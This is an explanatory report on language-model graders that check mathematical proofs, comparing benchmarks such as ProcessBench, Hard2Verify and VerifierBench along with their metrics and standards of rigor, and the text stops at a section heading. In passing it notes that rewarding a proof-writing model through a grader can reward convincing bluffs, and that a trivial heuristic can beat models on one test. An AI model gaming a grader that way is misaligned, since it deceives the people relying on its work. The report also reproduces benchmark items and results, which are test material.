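# Skeptical language-model graders of mathematical proofs and reasoning steps

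## What does a skeptical grader do, and what are its two kinds of mistake?

A skeptical grader is a language model told to search a written mathematical proof for errors and to accept the proof only if it finds none that matters. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write proofs of competition problems and occasionally of open research questions. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, mentions an OpenAI model that disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, with an argument written entirely in prose. Experts check such proofs accurately but slowly and expensively, as Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, so researchers increasingly use a second language model instead. This report calls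 the second model a grader, though papers also call it a verifier, a judge or a critic.

Developers mainly use the grader's verdicts to choose the highest-scoring of many proofs of the same problem, or to train a proof-writing model by rewarding it each time the grader accepts its work. The grader's mistakes therefore directly affect which proof is chosen or what the model learns.

### Why a program cannot simply check the proof

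A natural-language proof is an argument in ordinary sentences and mathematical notation, like those in textbooks and journals. Its author writes for a reader who can supply routine steps. To show that the sum of two odd numbers is even, a person might write the numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1 and note that their sum is 2(a + b + 1). The proof omits the rules of arithmetic that permit the regrouping because human readers don't need them stated.

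A program can grade many school and competition problems by comparing the final answer with an answer key. Ma and colleagues give two reasons why this fails for proofs. Some problems have no final answer. For example, one question from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) asks for a proof that, for every large enough odd n, the digits of a certain number all exceed a given bound. Other problems do have an answer, such as a list of all pairs of integers with some property, but a solver can reach the right list through faulty reasoning.

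A formal proof removes the doubt. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a proof is code, and a checking program accepts it only if every step follows by fixed rules from axioms and earlier results. The hard part is translating prose into code. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) write in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* that automatic translation still struggles with the breadth and ambiguity of natural-language proofs. Sun adds that Lean depends on libraries of definitions and theorems that people build and maintain by hand, which limits how far automated systems can formalize advanced mathematics.

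In two papers from October 2026, systems that use Lean to check proofs rejected correct work. The system in *LeanSide* (2026) translates students' written proofs into Lean and gives feedback on them. Experts read all 137 proofs from its user studies and found 56 fully correct. The system marked 11 of those 56 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete, so it failed to accept about a quarter of the correct proofs. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to label the steps of natural-language proofs without human annotators. In a blind audit, 13 of 30 steps that its pipeline had classed as mathematical errors were sound. Most of those 13 had failed in Lean for purely formal reasons.

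Lean's guarantee covers the code, but someone still has to judge whether the code expresses what the writer of the prose meant. A grader that reads the prose directly has to rely on judgment throughout.

### What goes in and what comes out

A grader receives at least a problem statement and a proposed proof. Some researchers also supply a reference solution, or a marking scheme that assigns points to the main stages of the argument. Naik and colleagues withhold both because a mathematician exploring a new question has neither. When Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) supply a reference solution in *AdvancedMathBench*, they instruct the grader to treat it as one valid approach among several and not to penalize a proof for using a different method.

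The instructions, or prompt, also set how suspicious the grader should be. Naik and colleagues print a range of prompts, including a standard one that asks for a careful analysis and then a verdict. The most suspicious, "Extreme Skeptic", tells the grader to presume the proof is incorrect, require a justification for every claim, however obvious, and reject the proof if there is any doubt about any step. A third prompt, "Skeptical Grading", also tells the grader to search hard for flaws, but not to nitpick. The grader must accept whatever a reasonable mathematician would accept and reject only for a specific, unfixable flaw. The last two prompts both describe a skeptical grader but differ on which errors matter, and much of the difficulty with such graders comes from that difference.

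The grader usually returns a written assessment, a list of objections and a verdict. An objection is one specific alleged error, with its location in the proof. The verdict takes one of four forms.

The simplest verdict is a single word, correct or incorrect. It suits a user who needs to decide whether to rely on a proof, but it doesn't distinguish a nearly correct proof from a hopeless attempt.

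A score from 0 to 7 keeps that difference. The scale comes from mathematics competitions. In the marking scheme Ma and colleagues show for a 2025 USAMO problem about polynomials, a solution earns one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and two points for each of three further stages. It loses one point for a minor gap, and it can't earn more than three if it stops after the second stage. The grader prompt printed in *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) requires such a score and a list of errors, which must be empty if the score is 7.

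Other graders label each step. Sun's system starts with every deduction marked "open" and tries to write it out in more detail. A step becomes "verified" if the expanded version is coherent and every outside theorem it uses has a proof or a precise citation. To call a step "flawed", the system must show the specific error, such as a false statement or an inference that doesn't follow. If it only fails to justify a hard step, the step stays open. The system accepts a proof only when every step is verified, so even one step left open at the end prevents acceptance.

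The fourth form is the position of the first wrong step. Kong and colleagues ask graders for this number, with −1 for a proof that has no error. The number is easy to compare with an expert's answer, but it can point to a minor slip instead of the fatal error that invalidates the proof. In one of their examples, a model tries to prove that among all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. Step 5 mixes up two sign conventions, which is easy to fix. The fatal error is in step 9, where the proof concludes that the circle is shortest. It has shown that a shortest curve, if one exists, must be a circle, but not that a shortest curve exists. For this reason, Kong and colleagues had their experts read past minor slips and record the two kinds of error separately.

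### Two mistakes under one name

Researchers test a grader by comparing its verdict on a proof with an expert label, a human verdict that can itself be wrong. A disagreement is either a false acceptance, in which the grader judges a flawed proof correct, or a false rejection, in which it judges a correct proof flawed.

A false acceptance can lead someone to rely on an unproved result, or a training process to reward a model for a convincing bluff. A false rejection can cause a correct proof to be discarded, or lead its author to try to fix an error that isn't there. A grader can trivially avoid all false acceptances by rejecting every proof, or all false rejections by accepting every proof. A claim that a grader "catches nearly all errors" therefore means little unless we also know how many correct proofs it rejected.

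The usual statistical vocabulary makes this harder to follow than it should be, because papers attach the phrase "false positive" to opposite events.

| Where the phrase appears | What "false positive" means there |
|---|---|
| Naik and colleagues | A correct proof that the grader rejects |
| Sun | Sound mathematics that the grader rejects out of pedantry |
| Kong and colleagues, error analysis | A flawed proof that the grader accepts |
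| Kong and colleagues, scoring prompt | An objection that doesn't match what the experts found |

Both usages are reasonable. A false positive is correct work marked wrong if "positive" means that the grader reports an error, and flawed work marked correct if "positive" means that the grader passes the work. But anyone who carries a false-positive rate from Naik and colleagues over to Kong and colleagues will reverse its meaning, and Kong and colleagues use both senses within one paper. The rest of this report therefore uses "false acceptance" and "false rejection", which are unambiguous, instead of "false positive" and "false negative".

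### How the scores work

Two rates describe a grader that gives yes-or-no verdicts. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct proofs that the grader accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of flawed proofs that it rejects. The false-rejection rate is one minus the TPR, and the false-acceptance rate is one minus the TNR.

Authors like to rank graders by one number, and they combine the two rates in different ways. Naik and colleagues use balanced accuracy, the ordinary average:

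Balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2

Kong and colleagues use Balanced F1, the harmonic mean:

Balanced F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR)

Balanced accuracy and Balanced F1 give correct and flawed proofs equal weight, however many of each the test contains. Plain accuracy does not, so a grader that rejects every proof unread has an accuracy of 90% on a collection where 90% of the proofs are flawed. Its balanced accuracy is 50% and its Balanced F1 is zero. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the two rates, so it is also lower when they are far apart, even if their ordinary average is the same.

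Neither formula shows which rate is low. Suppose two hypothetical graders each grade 100 correct proofs and 100 flawed ones.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate on correct proofs (TPR) | 95% | 40% |
| Rejection rate on flawed proofs (TNR) | 40% | 95% |
| Correct proofs rejected | 5 | 60 |
| Flawed proofs accepted | 60 | 5 |
| Balanced accuracy | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Balanced F1 | 56.3% | 56.3% |

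Grader A accepts most of the bad proofs and Grader B rejects most of the good ones, yet they tie on a leaderboard. A grader that correctly judged 67.5% of the good proofs and 67.5% of the bad ones would match them in balanced accuracy and beat them in Balanced F1. Balanced F1 therefore reveals that a grader's two rates are uneven, but a reader still needs the separate rates to know which is lower.

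Some papers, including *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025), report precision and recall instead. Recall is another name for the TPR. Precision is the share of accepted proofs that are correct, which is what a user of the grader most wants to know. Unlike the TPR and TNR, it depends on how many of the proofs being graded are correct. In the example above, 61% of the proofs that A accepts are correct, against 89% for B. If the problems get harder, so that only 100 proofs in 1,000 are correct, and both graders keep the same TPR and TNR, then A accepts 95 correct proofs and 540 flawed ones, and its precision falls to 15%. B accepts 40 correct proofs and 45 flawed ones, for a precision of 47%. On hard problems, where most attempts fail, even a modest false-acceptance rate can mean that a large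 share of the accepted proofs are flawed.

A grader can score fairly well without following the mathematics. On one widely used test set, Mahdavi and colleagues tried a crude rule that answers "incorrect" if the problem contains the word "triangle". Otherwise, it answers "correct" if the proof contains a row of three hyphens and "incorrect" if it doesn't. The rule was right 65% of the time and beat two language models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-8B. It worked because models often fail at geometry, and because the OpenAI models that wrote more of the correct proofs separated their sections with hyphens.

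A grader can also reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason. Suppose it had objected to an imaginary mistake in step 2 of the proof about the circle and missed the real one in step 9. That rejection would still count as a success in the TNR. Kong and colleagues therefore publish a second set of scores, in which a rejection gets full credit only if the grader's objections match the experts' in location and substance.

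Naik and colleagues also measure a grader's self-consistency. They give it the same proof three times and count how often all three verdicts agree. A consistent grader can still be wrong, but one whose verdicts change between readings is hard to rely on, whatever its average performance.

### How much may a proof leave to the reader?

To compute any of these rates, someone must first label each proof correct or flawed. This is easy when a proof's central claim is false. But many proofs have a sound main idea and a small gap, and their label depends on the standard of rigor.

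The most explicit standard comes from Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, a collection of more than 5,000 proofs by language models. Thirteen judges graded them, all of them former contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or people who had reached the last stages of selection for it. The organizers worried that such judges would be too severe, and wrote instructions to prevent it. A judge should mark a proof correct if it would earn at least 5 of 7 points in a full grading. The instructions list defects that cost only a point:

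- a small computational mistake that is easy to fix
- a missing edge case that is easy to settle
- a skipped step that follows without much reasoning or manual work

This generosity has limits. A proof fails if it calls a step trivial when the reason isn't immediately obvious, leaves out heavy algebra (even after outlining the method), generalizes from a pattern without proving anything about the pattern, or cites a theorem that a quick search can't find. The organizers had told the models not to skip steps, and they asked the judges to assume that a model which calls a step trivial doesn't know how to derive it. A referee who trusts a human author might accept the same omission, so what counts as a gap depends partly on who wrote the proof and what instructions the writer was given. Even with this detailed guidance, two judges of the same proof disagreed roughly one time in ten.

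Other researchers set the cutoff between correct and incorrect proofs differently. The table shows how a proof that loses a single point for one easily repaired slip would be labeled under four papers' criteria.

| Paper | Rule for "correct" | Label for the proof with one slip |
|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | At least 5 of 7 points | Correct |
| Mahdavi and colleagues, on the ProofBench data | 6 or 7 points | Correct |
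| Naik and colleagues, main results | 7 points only | Flawed |
| Kong and colleagues | No fatal error and no repairable one | Flawed |

The second and third rows both concern ProofBench, a set of expert-scored competition proofs that Ma and colleagues assembled. Both later papers test graders on it. If a grader accepts a 6-point proof from this set, the verdict is correct under Mahdavi and colleagues' rule but a false acceptance under Naik and colleagues' rule. Kong and colleagues use the strictest rule, which counts a proof as correct only if the experts recorded no error of either kind, although their annotation guide says that repairable errors don't necessarily invalidate a proof.

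Counting almost-correct proofs as correct can change the labels on a large share of a test. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 graded solutions split roughly equally among four classes: correct (7 points), almost correct with minor errors (6), mostly incorrect (1) and completely incorrect (0). Counting the second class as correct about doubles the number of correct proofs. When Naik and colleagues repeated their analysis of this set with the looser rule, balanced accuracy and self-consistency shifted for most models. Their main proposal, a vote among several different prompts, helped under both rules. This supports their comparison between methods, but error rates from papers that use different rules still aren't directly comparable.

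Points on a scale don't settle every case, because branches of mathematics differ in what they take for granted. One prompt used by Naik and colleagues tells the grader to forgive missing computational detail in geometry if the main argument holds, but to insist on every case in number theory. In research, the conventions are often unwritten. Sun describes a valid proof about a subgroup of a certain kind of Lie group (a group of continuous symmetries). Specialists in that area assume without comment that such a group is "linear", meaning that its elements can be written as matrices, though the general definition doesn't guarantee this. Sun's system identified the missing assumption but did not add it, and never accepted the proof.

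This counts as a false rejection under the expert label. Sun instead sees it as evidence that the benchmark is ambiguous, because the text omits the assumption. He is right about the text, but the experts' verdict is still correct for readers in the field, who know the convention and would find nothing to repair. A newcomer to the field might find the objection useful.

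## How well do models find the wrong step in a worked solution?

A grader can reject a flawed proof because of an imaginary error, and the rejection still counts toward its TNR. It is much less likely to get credit by luck if it must also locate the error. In the first-error task, a grader gives the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if there is none. On a flawed solution, its answer is correct only if it matches the step that human experts chose.

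Researchers have mostly used two collections to test whether models can find the wrong step. ProcessBench (December 2024) contains mainly problems with a short final answer, and good graders now score highly on it. Hard2Verify (October 2025) contains mainly open-ended problems answered by much stronger models. Several graders that scored reasonably well on ProcessBench did very badly on Hard2Verify.

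### ProcessBench

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected 3,400 solutions by twelve models from the Qwen and Llama families. The problems come from four existing tests: GSM8K (grade-school problems) and MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (competition problems).

One problem asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. Step 0 of the solution recalls that cosine repeats every 360°, and step 1 correctly replaces 568° with 208°. Step 2 uses the identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, and arrives at cos(−28°). Experts labeled step 2 as the first error. Step 3 replaces cos(−28°) with cos 28°, which is valid reasoning from a false premise, so experts could reasonably call it right or wrong. Zheng and colleagues ask only for the first error because later steps can be ambiguous in this way.

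Three annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics read each solution alongside a reference solution. If they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues brought in a fourth and then a fifth, and discarded the solution unless three annotators gave the same answer. This removed about 30% of the solutions. The rest are therefore cases on which experts can agree, and a grader will meet less clear ones in practice. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that were kept, the first three annotators agreed only 48% of the time.

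The annotation also showed that a solution with a correct final answer can contain faulty reasoning. Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Among those with the right answer, the experts found a faulty step in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions and 51.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions.

The ProcessBench score, called F1 in the paper, uses the same formula as Balanced F1, but its TNR counts a flawed solution as caught only if the grader correctly identifies the wrong step.

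### Prompted models and process reward models

Zheng and colleagues tested two kinds of grader. One was a general language model prompted to examine the solution paragraph by paragraph. The other was a process reward model (PRM), which is trained to score each step. The first step that scores below a cutoff is taken as the predicted error. Raising the cutoff makes a PRM stricter, much as a harsher prompt is meant to do for a general model.

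The table shows some of the 2024 results. The two middle columns cover Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four sets for most graders, and the last column shows the average F1 over all four.

| Grader | Flawed solutions, right step named | Correct solutions accepted | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 14.2% | 73.0% | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 29.8% | 86.3% | 56.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.0% | 0.8% | 5.1 |
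| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 19.0% | 96.3% | 45.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.2% | 65.6% | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 55.7% | 68.0% | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | 74.8% | 91.7% | 87.9 |

Llama-3.1-8B reported errors in almost every correct solution, while Qwen2.5-Math-72B accepted nearly all of them but missed most errors. The two strongest graders, QwQ-32B-Preview and o1-mini, are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. QwQ caught a false cosine identity by substituting θ = 30° and finding that the two sides had opposite signs.

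Most PRMs did poorly, and Zheng and colleagues blame the training labels. Human labels are expensive, so Math-Shepherd labeled each step with an estimate of how likely it was to lead to the correct final answer. This estimate depends on which model completes the solution. It also gives credit to wrong steps that happen to lead to the right answer, and such steps are common on hard problems. Zheng and colleagues trained their own PRM on PRM800K, a large set of human step labels, and it beat every other PRM they tested.

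Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, divide grading failures into three kinds: missing an error, naming the wrong step, and rejecting a correct solution. Their examples come from Qwen3-8B, a small model. In one, a solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59. The grader repeated the calculation in words without redoing it, and accepted the step. In another, it rejected a correct area calculation for a 4-by-5-yard rectangle because it wasn't clear which side was the length. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the model often leans towards a verdict before it writes its analysis, and they found they could push it towards acceptance or rejection by altering its internal activations.

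### Scores since 2024

Process reward models (PRMs) have improved considerably. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists an average of 78.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. The paper's own grader, FARE-20B, writes out a critique and nearly matched GPT-5 when both received the same prompt. Step labels still seem to matter. In the comparison reported in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-PRM had the strongest overall result, helped by additional large-scale step supervision.

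*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 75.8 for a 14-billion-parameter PRM. The highest score in its table is still o1-mini's 87.9, from 2024. The table includes no recent frontier model, so it is weak evidence of how well the best available graders perform.

Small differences between scores deserve little weight. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) reports that changing a few words of the prompt moved F1 by as much as 3 to 4 points on the two hardest ProcessBench sets. Some graders also failed to return a usable verdict, sometimes because they started solving the problem themselves.

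Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) argue in *OPV* that ProcessBench is close to saturated, meaning that it no longer separates good graders from each other. Their results support this for detecting errors, but less so for locating them. A majority vote over eight runs of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, was 96.2% accurate at deciding whether a solution contained an error, 90.4% when it also had to place the error within one step of the expert label, and 84.7% when it had to name the exact step. Nearly half of the drop from 96.2% to 84.7% came from answers that were one step off.

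Wu and colleagues attribute the high scores to the solutions, which came from models that did not reason at length. Such models tend to make elementary mistakes. ProcessBench also contains few problems that ask for a proof.

### Hard2Verify

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests graders on the mistakes of the strongest models then available. Its 80 problems come from recent competitions, including the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates and the 2025 IMO. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a step-by-step solution to every problem. After removing unsuitable responses, such as those with only a few long, dense steps, the team had 200 answers with 1,860 steps. About 78.5% of the answers are to open-ended problems, which a grader can't check by comparing a final result with one it has memorized. The paper appeared at the 2026 meeting of the Association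 for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

The annotation took more than 500 hours and involved 52 annotators, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Grading an answer took 90 minutes on average and up to four hours. Three rounds of review followed the first grading.

Pandit and colleagues gave their annotators strict rules. A step counted as wrong if it relied on a wrong step, whereas a school examiner may give credit for correct work that follows from an earlier mistake ("error carried forward"). If a proof said that a second case followed "by a similar argument", annotators had to check that it did. If a proof left out a case, there was no faulty line to mark, so they marked its conclusion as wrong. They also recorded every error, however minor.

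By this standard, 58% of the steps were correct, but the published rates imply that only 42 of the 200 complete answers were entirely correct. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, yet only 4 of its 72 answers had no wrong step. Because there are only 42 correct answers, changing a grader's verdict on one of them changes its whole-answer TPR by 2.4 percentage points.

The 29 graders included 23 prompted models and six PRMs. Pandit and colleagues scored them on three tasks:

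- In the step-level task, the grader labels every step right or wrong.
- In the whole-answer task, an answer passes only if the grader has labeled every step right.
- In the first-error task, the grader names the earliest wrong step, as on ProcessBench.

Each cell below gives the TPR followed by the TNR, in percent.

| Grader | Step-level | Whole answer | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4 / 78.7 | 85.7 / 93.7 | 78.6 / 62.7 |
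| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2 / 78.6 | 81.0 / 90.5 | 52.4 / 52.5 |
| o3 | 95.1 / 62.3 | 90.5 / 75.9 | 73.8 / 46.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5 / 61.7 | 88.1 / 79.7 | 78.6 / 49.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 / 43.7 | 97.6 / 58.9 | 81.0 / 25.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2 / 14.1 | 97.6 / 20.3 | 92.9 / 12.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4 / 10.1 | 97.6 / 16.5 | 97.6 / 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5 / 22.1 | 55.6 / 78.0 | 55.6 / 28.0 |

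The table shows how the weaker models failed, but not what current graders can do, since these models are now about a year old or older. Nearly all the prompted models accepted most correct steps and differed mainly in how many wrong steps they caught. The weakest accepted almost every step. Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 on ProcessBench, but its Balanced F1 for first errors on Hard2Verify was 2.5. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 and 37.3 on the same two measures.

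GPT-5 looks better at catching whole flawed answers than single wrong steps because a flawed answer usually has several wrong steps to catch. One error makes every step that depends on it wrong, and the grader rejects the answer if it flags any step, so it may reject an answer without finding the original mistake. Pandit and colleagues also worked out the first error from each grader's step labels. Their figures imply that GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 flawed answers but correctly located the first error in only 107. In the other 41, it either objected to a sound step or missed the first error and caught a later one. Those 41 rejections are as useful as the rest to someone choosing among finished proofs, but they would point a proof's author to the wrong place.

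Using the step labels this way sometimes worked better than asking directly for the first error. Balanced F1 rose from 69.7 to 75.7 for GPT-5 and from 52.5 to 62.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but fell from 45.2 to 33.6 for Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight model from ByteDance. Pandit and colleagues suggest that labeling every step makes a model read more closely, which helps only if the model can judge the steps. They advise trying both prompts on each model.

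#### Claims without enough support

Pandit and colleagues read Seed-OSS-36B's assessments of solutions to several IMO-level problems and found that it repeatedly accepted claims that were only partly justified. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal at a single point and then treated them as equal everywhere. The grader accepted the step without mentioning the generalization. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split an argument into cases and left one out. The annotators noticed the missing case and found that the solution hadn't properly explained how it used a theorem, but the grader accepted the step.

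A skeptical prompt is meant to prevent this failure. In both examples, though, the grader had to notice an omission, and a model told to be suspicious still has to work out which case is missing.

#### More computation

Graders scored better when they were allowed to reason for longer. Moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting raised step-level Balanced F1 from 59.7 to 70.9 for gpt-oss-20B and from 61.5 to 74.6 for gpt-oss-120B. GPT-5 improved by 12.3% relative to its score on the lowest setting.

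Pandit and colleagues then used the extra computation for many short attempts, running gpt-oss-20B repeatedly on its lowest setting and taking a majority vote on each step. Voting across 4 to 16 attempts was hardly better than a single attempt. The researchers suggest that checking a proof is sequential work, so several rushed readings can't replace one careful reading. However, the experiment covers only one model and one way of combining verdicts, and a majority vote can't recover an error that most of the attempts miss.

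#### Models checking their own work

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to accept a correct step if they had written it themselves. Gemini accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps but 85.1% of GPT-5's. Both models had the most trouble catching errors in Gemini's answers, so Gemini was worst at catching its own mistakes. GPT-5 judged its own work more reliably. All three models found Claude Sonnet 4's errors the easiest to catch.

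Pandit and colleagues also compared the share of steps each model wrote correctly with the share of all those steps it later graded correctly. The second share was higher on most problems, which they take as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving. This is a low bar, because a model that accepts every step agrees with the experts on exactly the steps it wrote correctly, which makes the two shares equal. A higher second share shows only that the model rejected more wrong steps than correct ones.

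Later papers use Hard2Verify to test new grading methods, among them *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) and *Reasoning Jury* (2026).

### What a first-error label leaves out

The proof about the circle, which has a minor slip in step 5 and a fatal gap in step 9, shows how first-error scoring can mislead. A grader that answers "5" is marked right even if it never noticed the gap, while one that sensibly ignores the slip and answers "9" is marked wrong. For this reason, Kong and colleagues collected whole-chain labels for their test set, VerifierBench.

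Labeling every step doesn't solve this by itself. Hard2Verify labels each step, but errors carry forward, so some of its 780 wrong steps contain a new error and others only inherit one. The labels also don't distinguish fatal errors from small ones, so a grader can receive the same penalty for missing a harmless slip as for missing an error that invalidates the argument.

Graders also have difficulty with solutions that change direction. Reasoning models often try an idea, find that it fails and go back, and a grader that sees only the steps so far may call the abandoned attempt the first error. Without access to later steps, Zhang and colleagues' grader found the right first error in 49.2% of cases and named the wrong step in 37.6%. With access, it named the wrong step in 15.7%, largely because it stopped penalizing abandoned attempts. Wu and colleagues have a model summarize the solution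 and remove abandoned attempts before grading. The grader then judges only the summary, so it will miss any error that the summarizer drops or repairs.

*PRMBench* (2025) separates errors by kind instead of severity. Its builders started from correct solutions in PRM800K and used a language model to insert errors, which makes the kind of error known in advance but may not resemble the mistakes models make naturally. The errors fall into three groups:

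- Simplicity covers redundant steps and circular reasoning.
- Soundness covers false statements and steps that conflict with the rest of the solution.
- Sensitivity covers missing conditions and misleading details, and also tests whether a grader accepts different valid solutions to one problem.

Zhang and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model scored 77.6 on soundness but 67.2 on simplicity. Its 80.2 on sensitivity overstates its ability, because the part about different valid solutions is so easy that most models score close to 100. On the part about missing conditions, it scored 65.9. That weakness matters for proofs, as the two examples from Hard2Verify show. Redundancy matters much less, because although flagging a redundant step improves a grader's score on PRMBench, rejecting a proof for that reason is a false rejection.

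### How false alarms add up

Step-by-step grading has a cost that step-level scores hide. If a proof passes only when every step passes, a single false alarm is enough to reject it. Suppose that a grader wrongly flags each correct step with probability p, independently of the others. It then accepts a correct proof of n steps with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and rejects it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

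If a grader wrongly flags 1% of correct steps, it rejects 18% of correct 20-step proofs. At 2%, it rejects 33%. To reject only 5% of them, it could wrongly flag only about one correct step in 400. For correct proofs of 100 steps, a 1% rate per step would lead it to reject 63%.

Real false alarms are not independent. The Hard2Verify results can show how far off the formula is, because the answers average about nine steps.

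| Grader | Correct steps accepted | Correct nine-step answers accepted, by the formula | Correct answers actually accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 59% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 32% | 81.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 80% | 97.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 37% | 55.6% |

All four graders accepted many more correct answers than the formula predicts. The comparison is rough because wholly correct answers may be shorter than average. The PRM's last figure also appears to be based on only 18 correct answers, since Pandit and colleagues used half of the collection to choose its cutoff. But the gaps for the prompted models are large, and there are good reasons to expect them.

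False alarms cluster within a proof. A grader that misreads a definition will object every time the proof uses it. The Hard2Verify prompt strengthens this effect by telling the grader to mark a step wrong if it relies on an earlier error, so one mistaken objection can lead the grader to mark later steps wrong too. Ten false alarms in the same proof cause only one false rejection, instead of the ten they would cause if spread over ten proofs.

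Another explanation is that a grader may be more likely to object to a correct step when it appears in a flawed answer. GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 61 of the 1,080 correct steps but rejected only 6 of the 42 correct answers. The false alarms must therefore all be in those six answers or among the correct steps of flawed ones. A false alarm in a flawed answer can put the error in the wrong place, but it can't cause the rejection of a correct answer.

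Clustering of false alarms reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With 20 steps and a 1% false-alarm rate on each, the share of correct proofs rejected can be as low as 1%, if all the alarms fall in the same proofs, or as high as 20%, if no proof has more than one. If the alarms are independent, the share is 18%. Alarms may be closer to independent when a system checks each step in a separate run than when it reads the whole proof at once, because a misreading in one run doesn't automatically carry over to the next. Sun's step-by-step system tries to confirm each suspected flaw and reopens the step if the objection doesn't hold up. If such a check halved the false-alarm rate from 2% to 1%, the rejection rate for correct 20-step proofs would fall from 33% to 18%, assuming independence.

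## How often do graders accept flawed proofs and reject correct ones, and why?

VerifierBench, a test set built by Kong and colleagues, has the most detailed recent figures on how graders judge whole proofs. The best graders tested on it accepted more than a quarter of the flawed proofs and rejected about a fifth of the correct ones. Several others accepted nearly every correct proof but also accepted more than half of the flawed ones.

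### Verdicts on hard university-level proofs

VerifierBench contains 888 proofs by language models. The problems come from undergraduate exams, doctoral qualifying exams, textbooks and a contest for university students. Experts with doctoral-level training recorded the first fatal error in each proof, any recoverable (easily repaired) errors before it, and an explanation. The experts could see model-written assessments of each proof as they worked. They were told not to trust these, but the assessments may still have influenced some labels.

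Kong and colleagues filtered the proofs by difficulty before any expert read them. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, an open model, graded each proof several times. The researchers dropped problems whose proofs it consistently accepted, along with individual proofs whose verdict was obvious, and kept plausible proofs on which its verdicts varied. The error rates therefore describe hard cases, and most graders would probably do better on a random sample of model-written proofs. The filter may also have put Intern-S2 at a disadvantage, since it selected proofs that this model graded inconsistently.

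Each grader received the problem and the proof, but no reference solution. A moderately skeptical prompt told the grader to accept a claim only if the proof justified it, and to judge a plausible but poorly supported step conservatively. The table shows percentages averaged over four attempts. The last two columns also account for the grader's stated reasons.

| Grader | TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 | TNR with reasons | Balanced F1 with reasons |
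|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 55.1 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 74.1 | 55.8 | 65.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 73.9 | 51.5 | 63.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.8 | 63.1 | 70.9 | 50.3 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5 | 55.2 | 68.9 | 43.0 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9 | 65.0 | 65.9 | 50.8 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0 | 49.0 | 64.4 | 39.1 | 55.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 38.7 | 55.0 | 32.0 | 47.9 |
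| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 95.2 | 38.7 | 55.0 | 30.7 | 46.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 54.4 | 35.0 | 51.0 |

The table covers only models available in late July 2026. The identical verdict scores for gpt-oss-120b and Intern-S2 could be a coincidence or a copying error.

Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 4% of the correct proofs but accepted 62% of the flawed ones. GPT-5.5-xhigh (GPT-5.5 on its highest reasoning setting) rejected 21% of the correct proofs and accepted 27% of the flawed ones. If only one proof in five were correct and these rates still held, 42% of the proofs that GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted would be correct, compared with 28% for Claude. Someone who can have an expert read every accepted proof might still choose Claude, because it rejects far fewer correct ones.

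#### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

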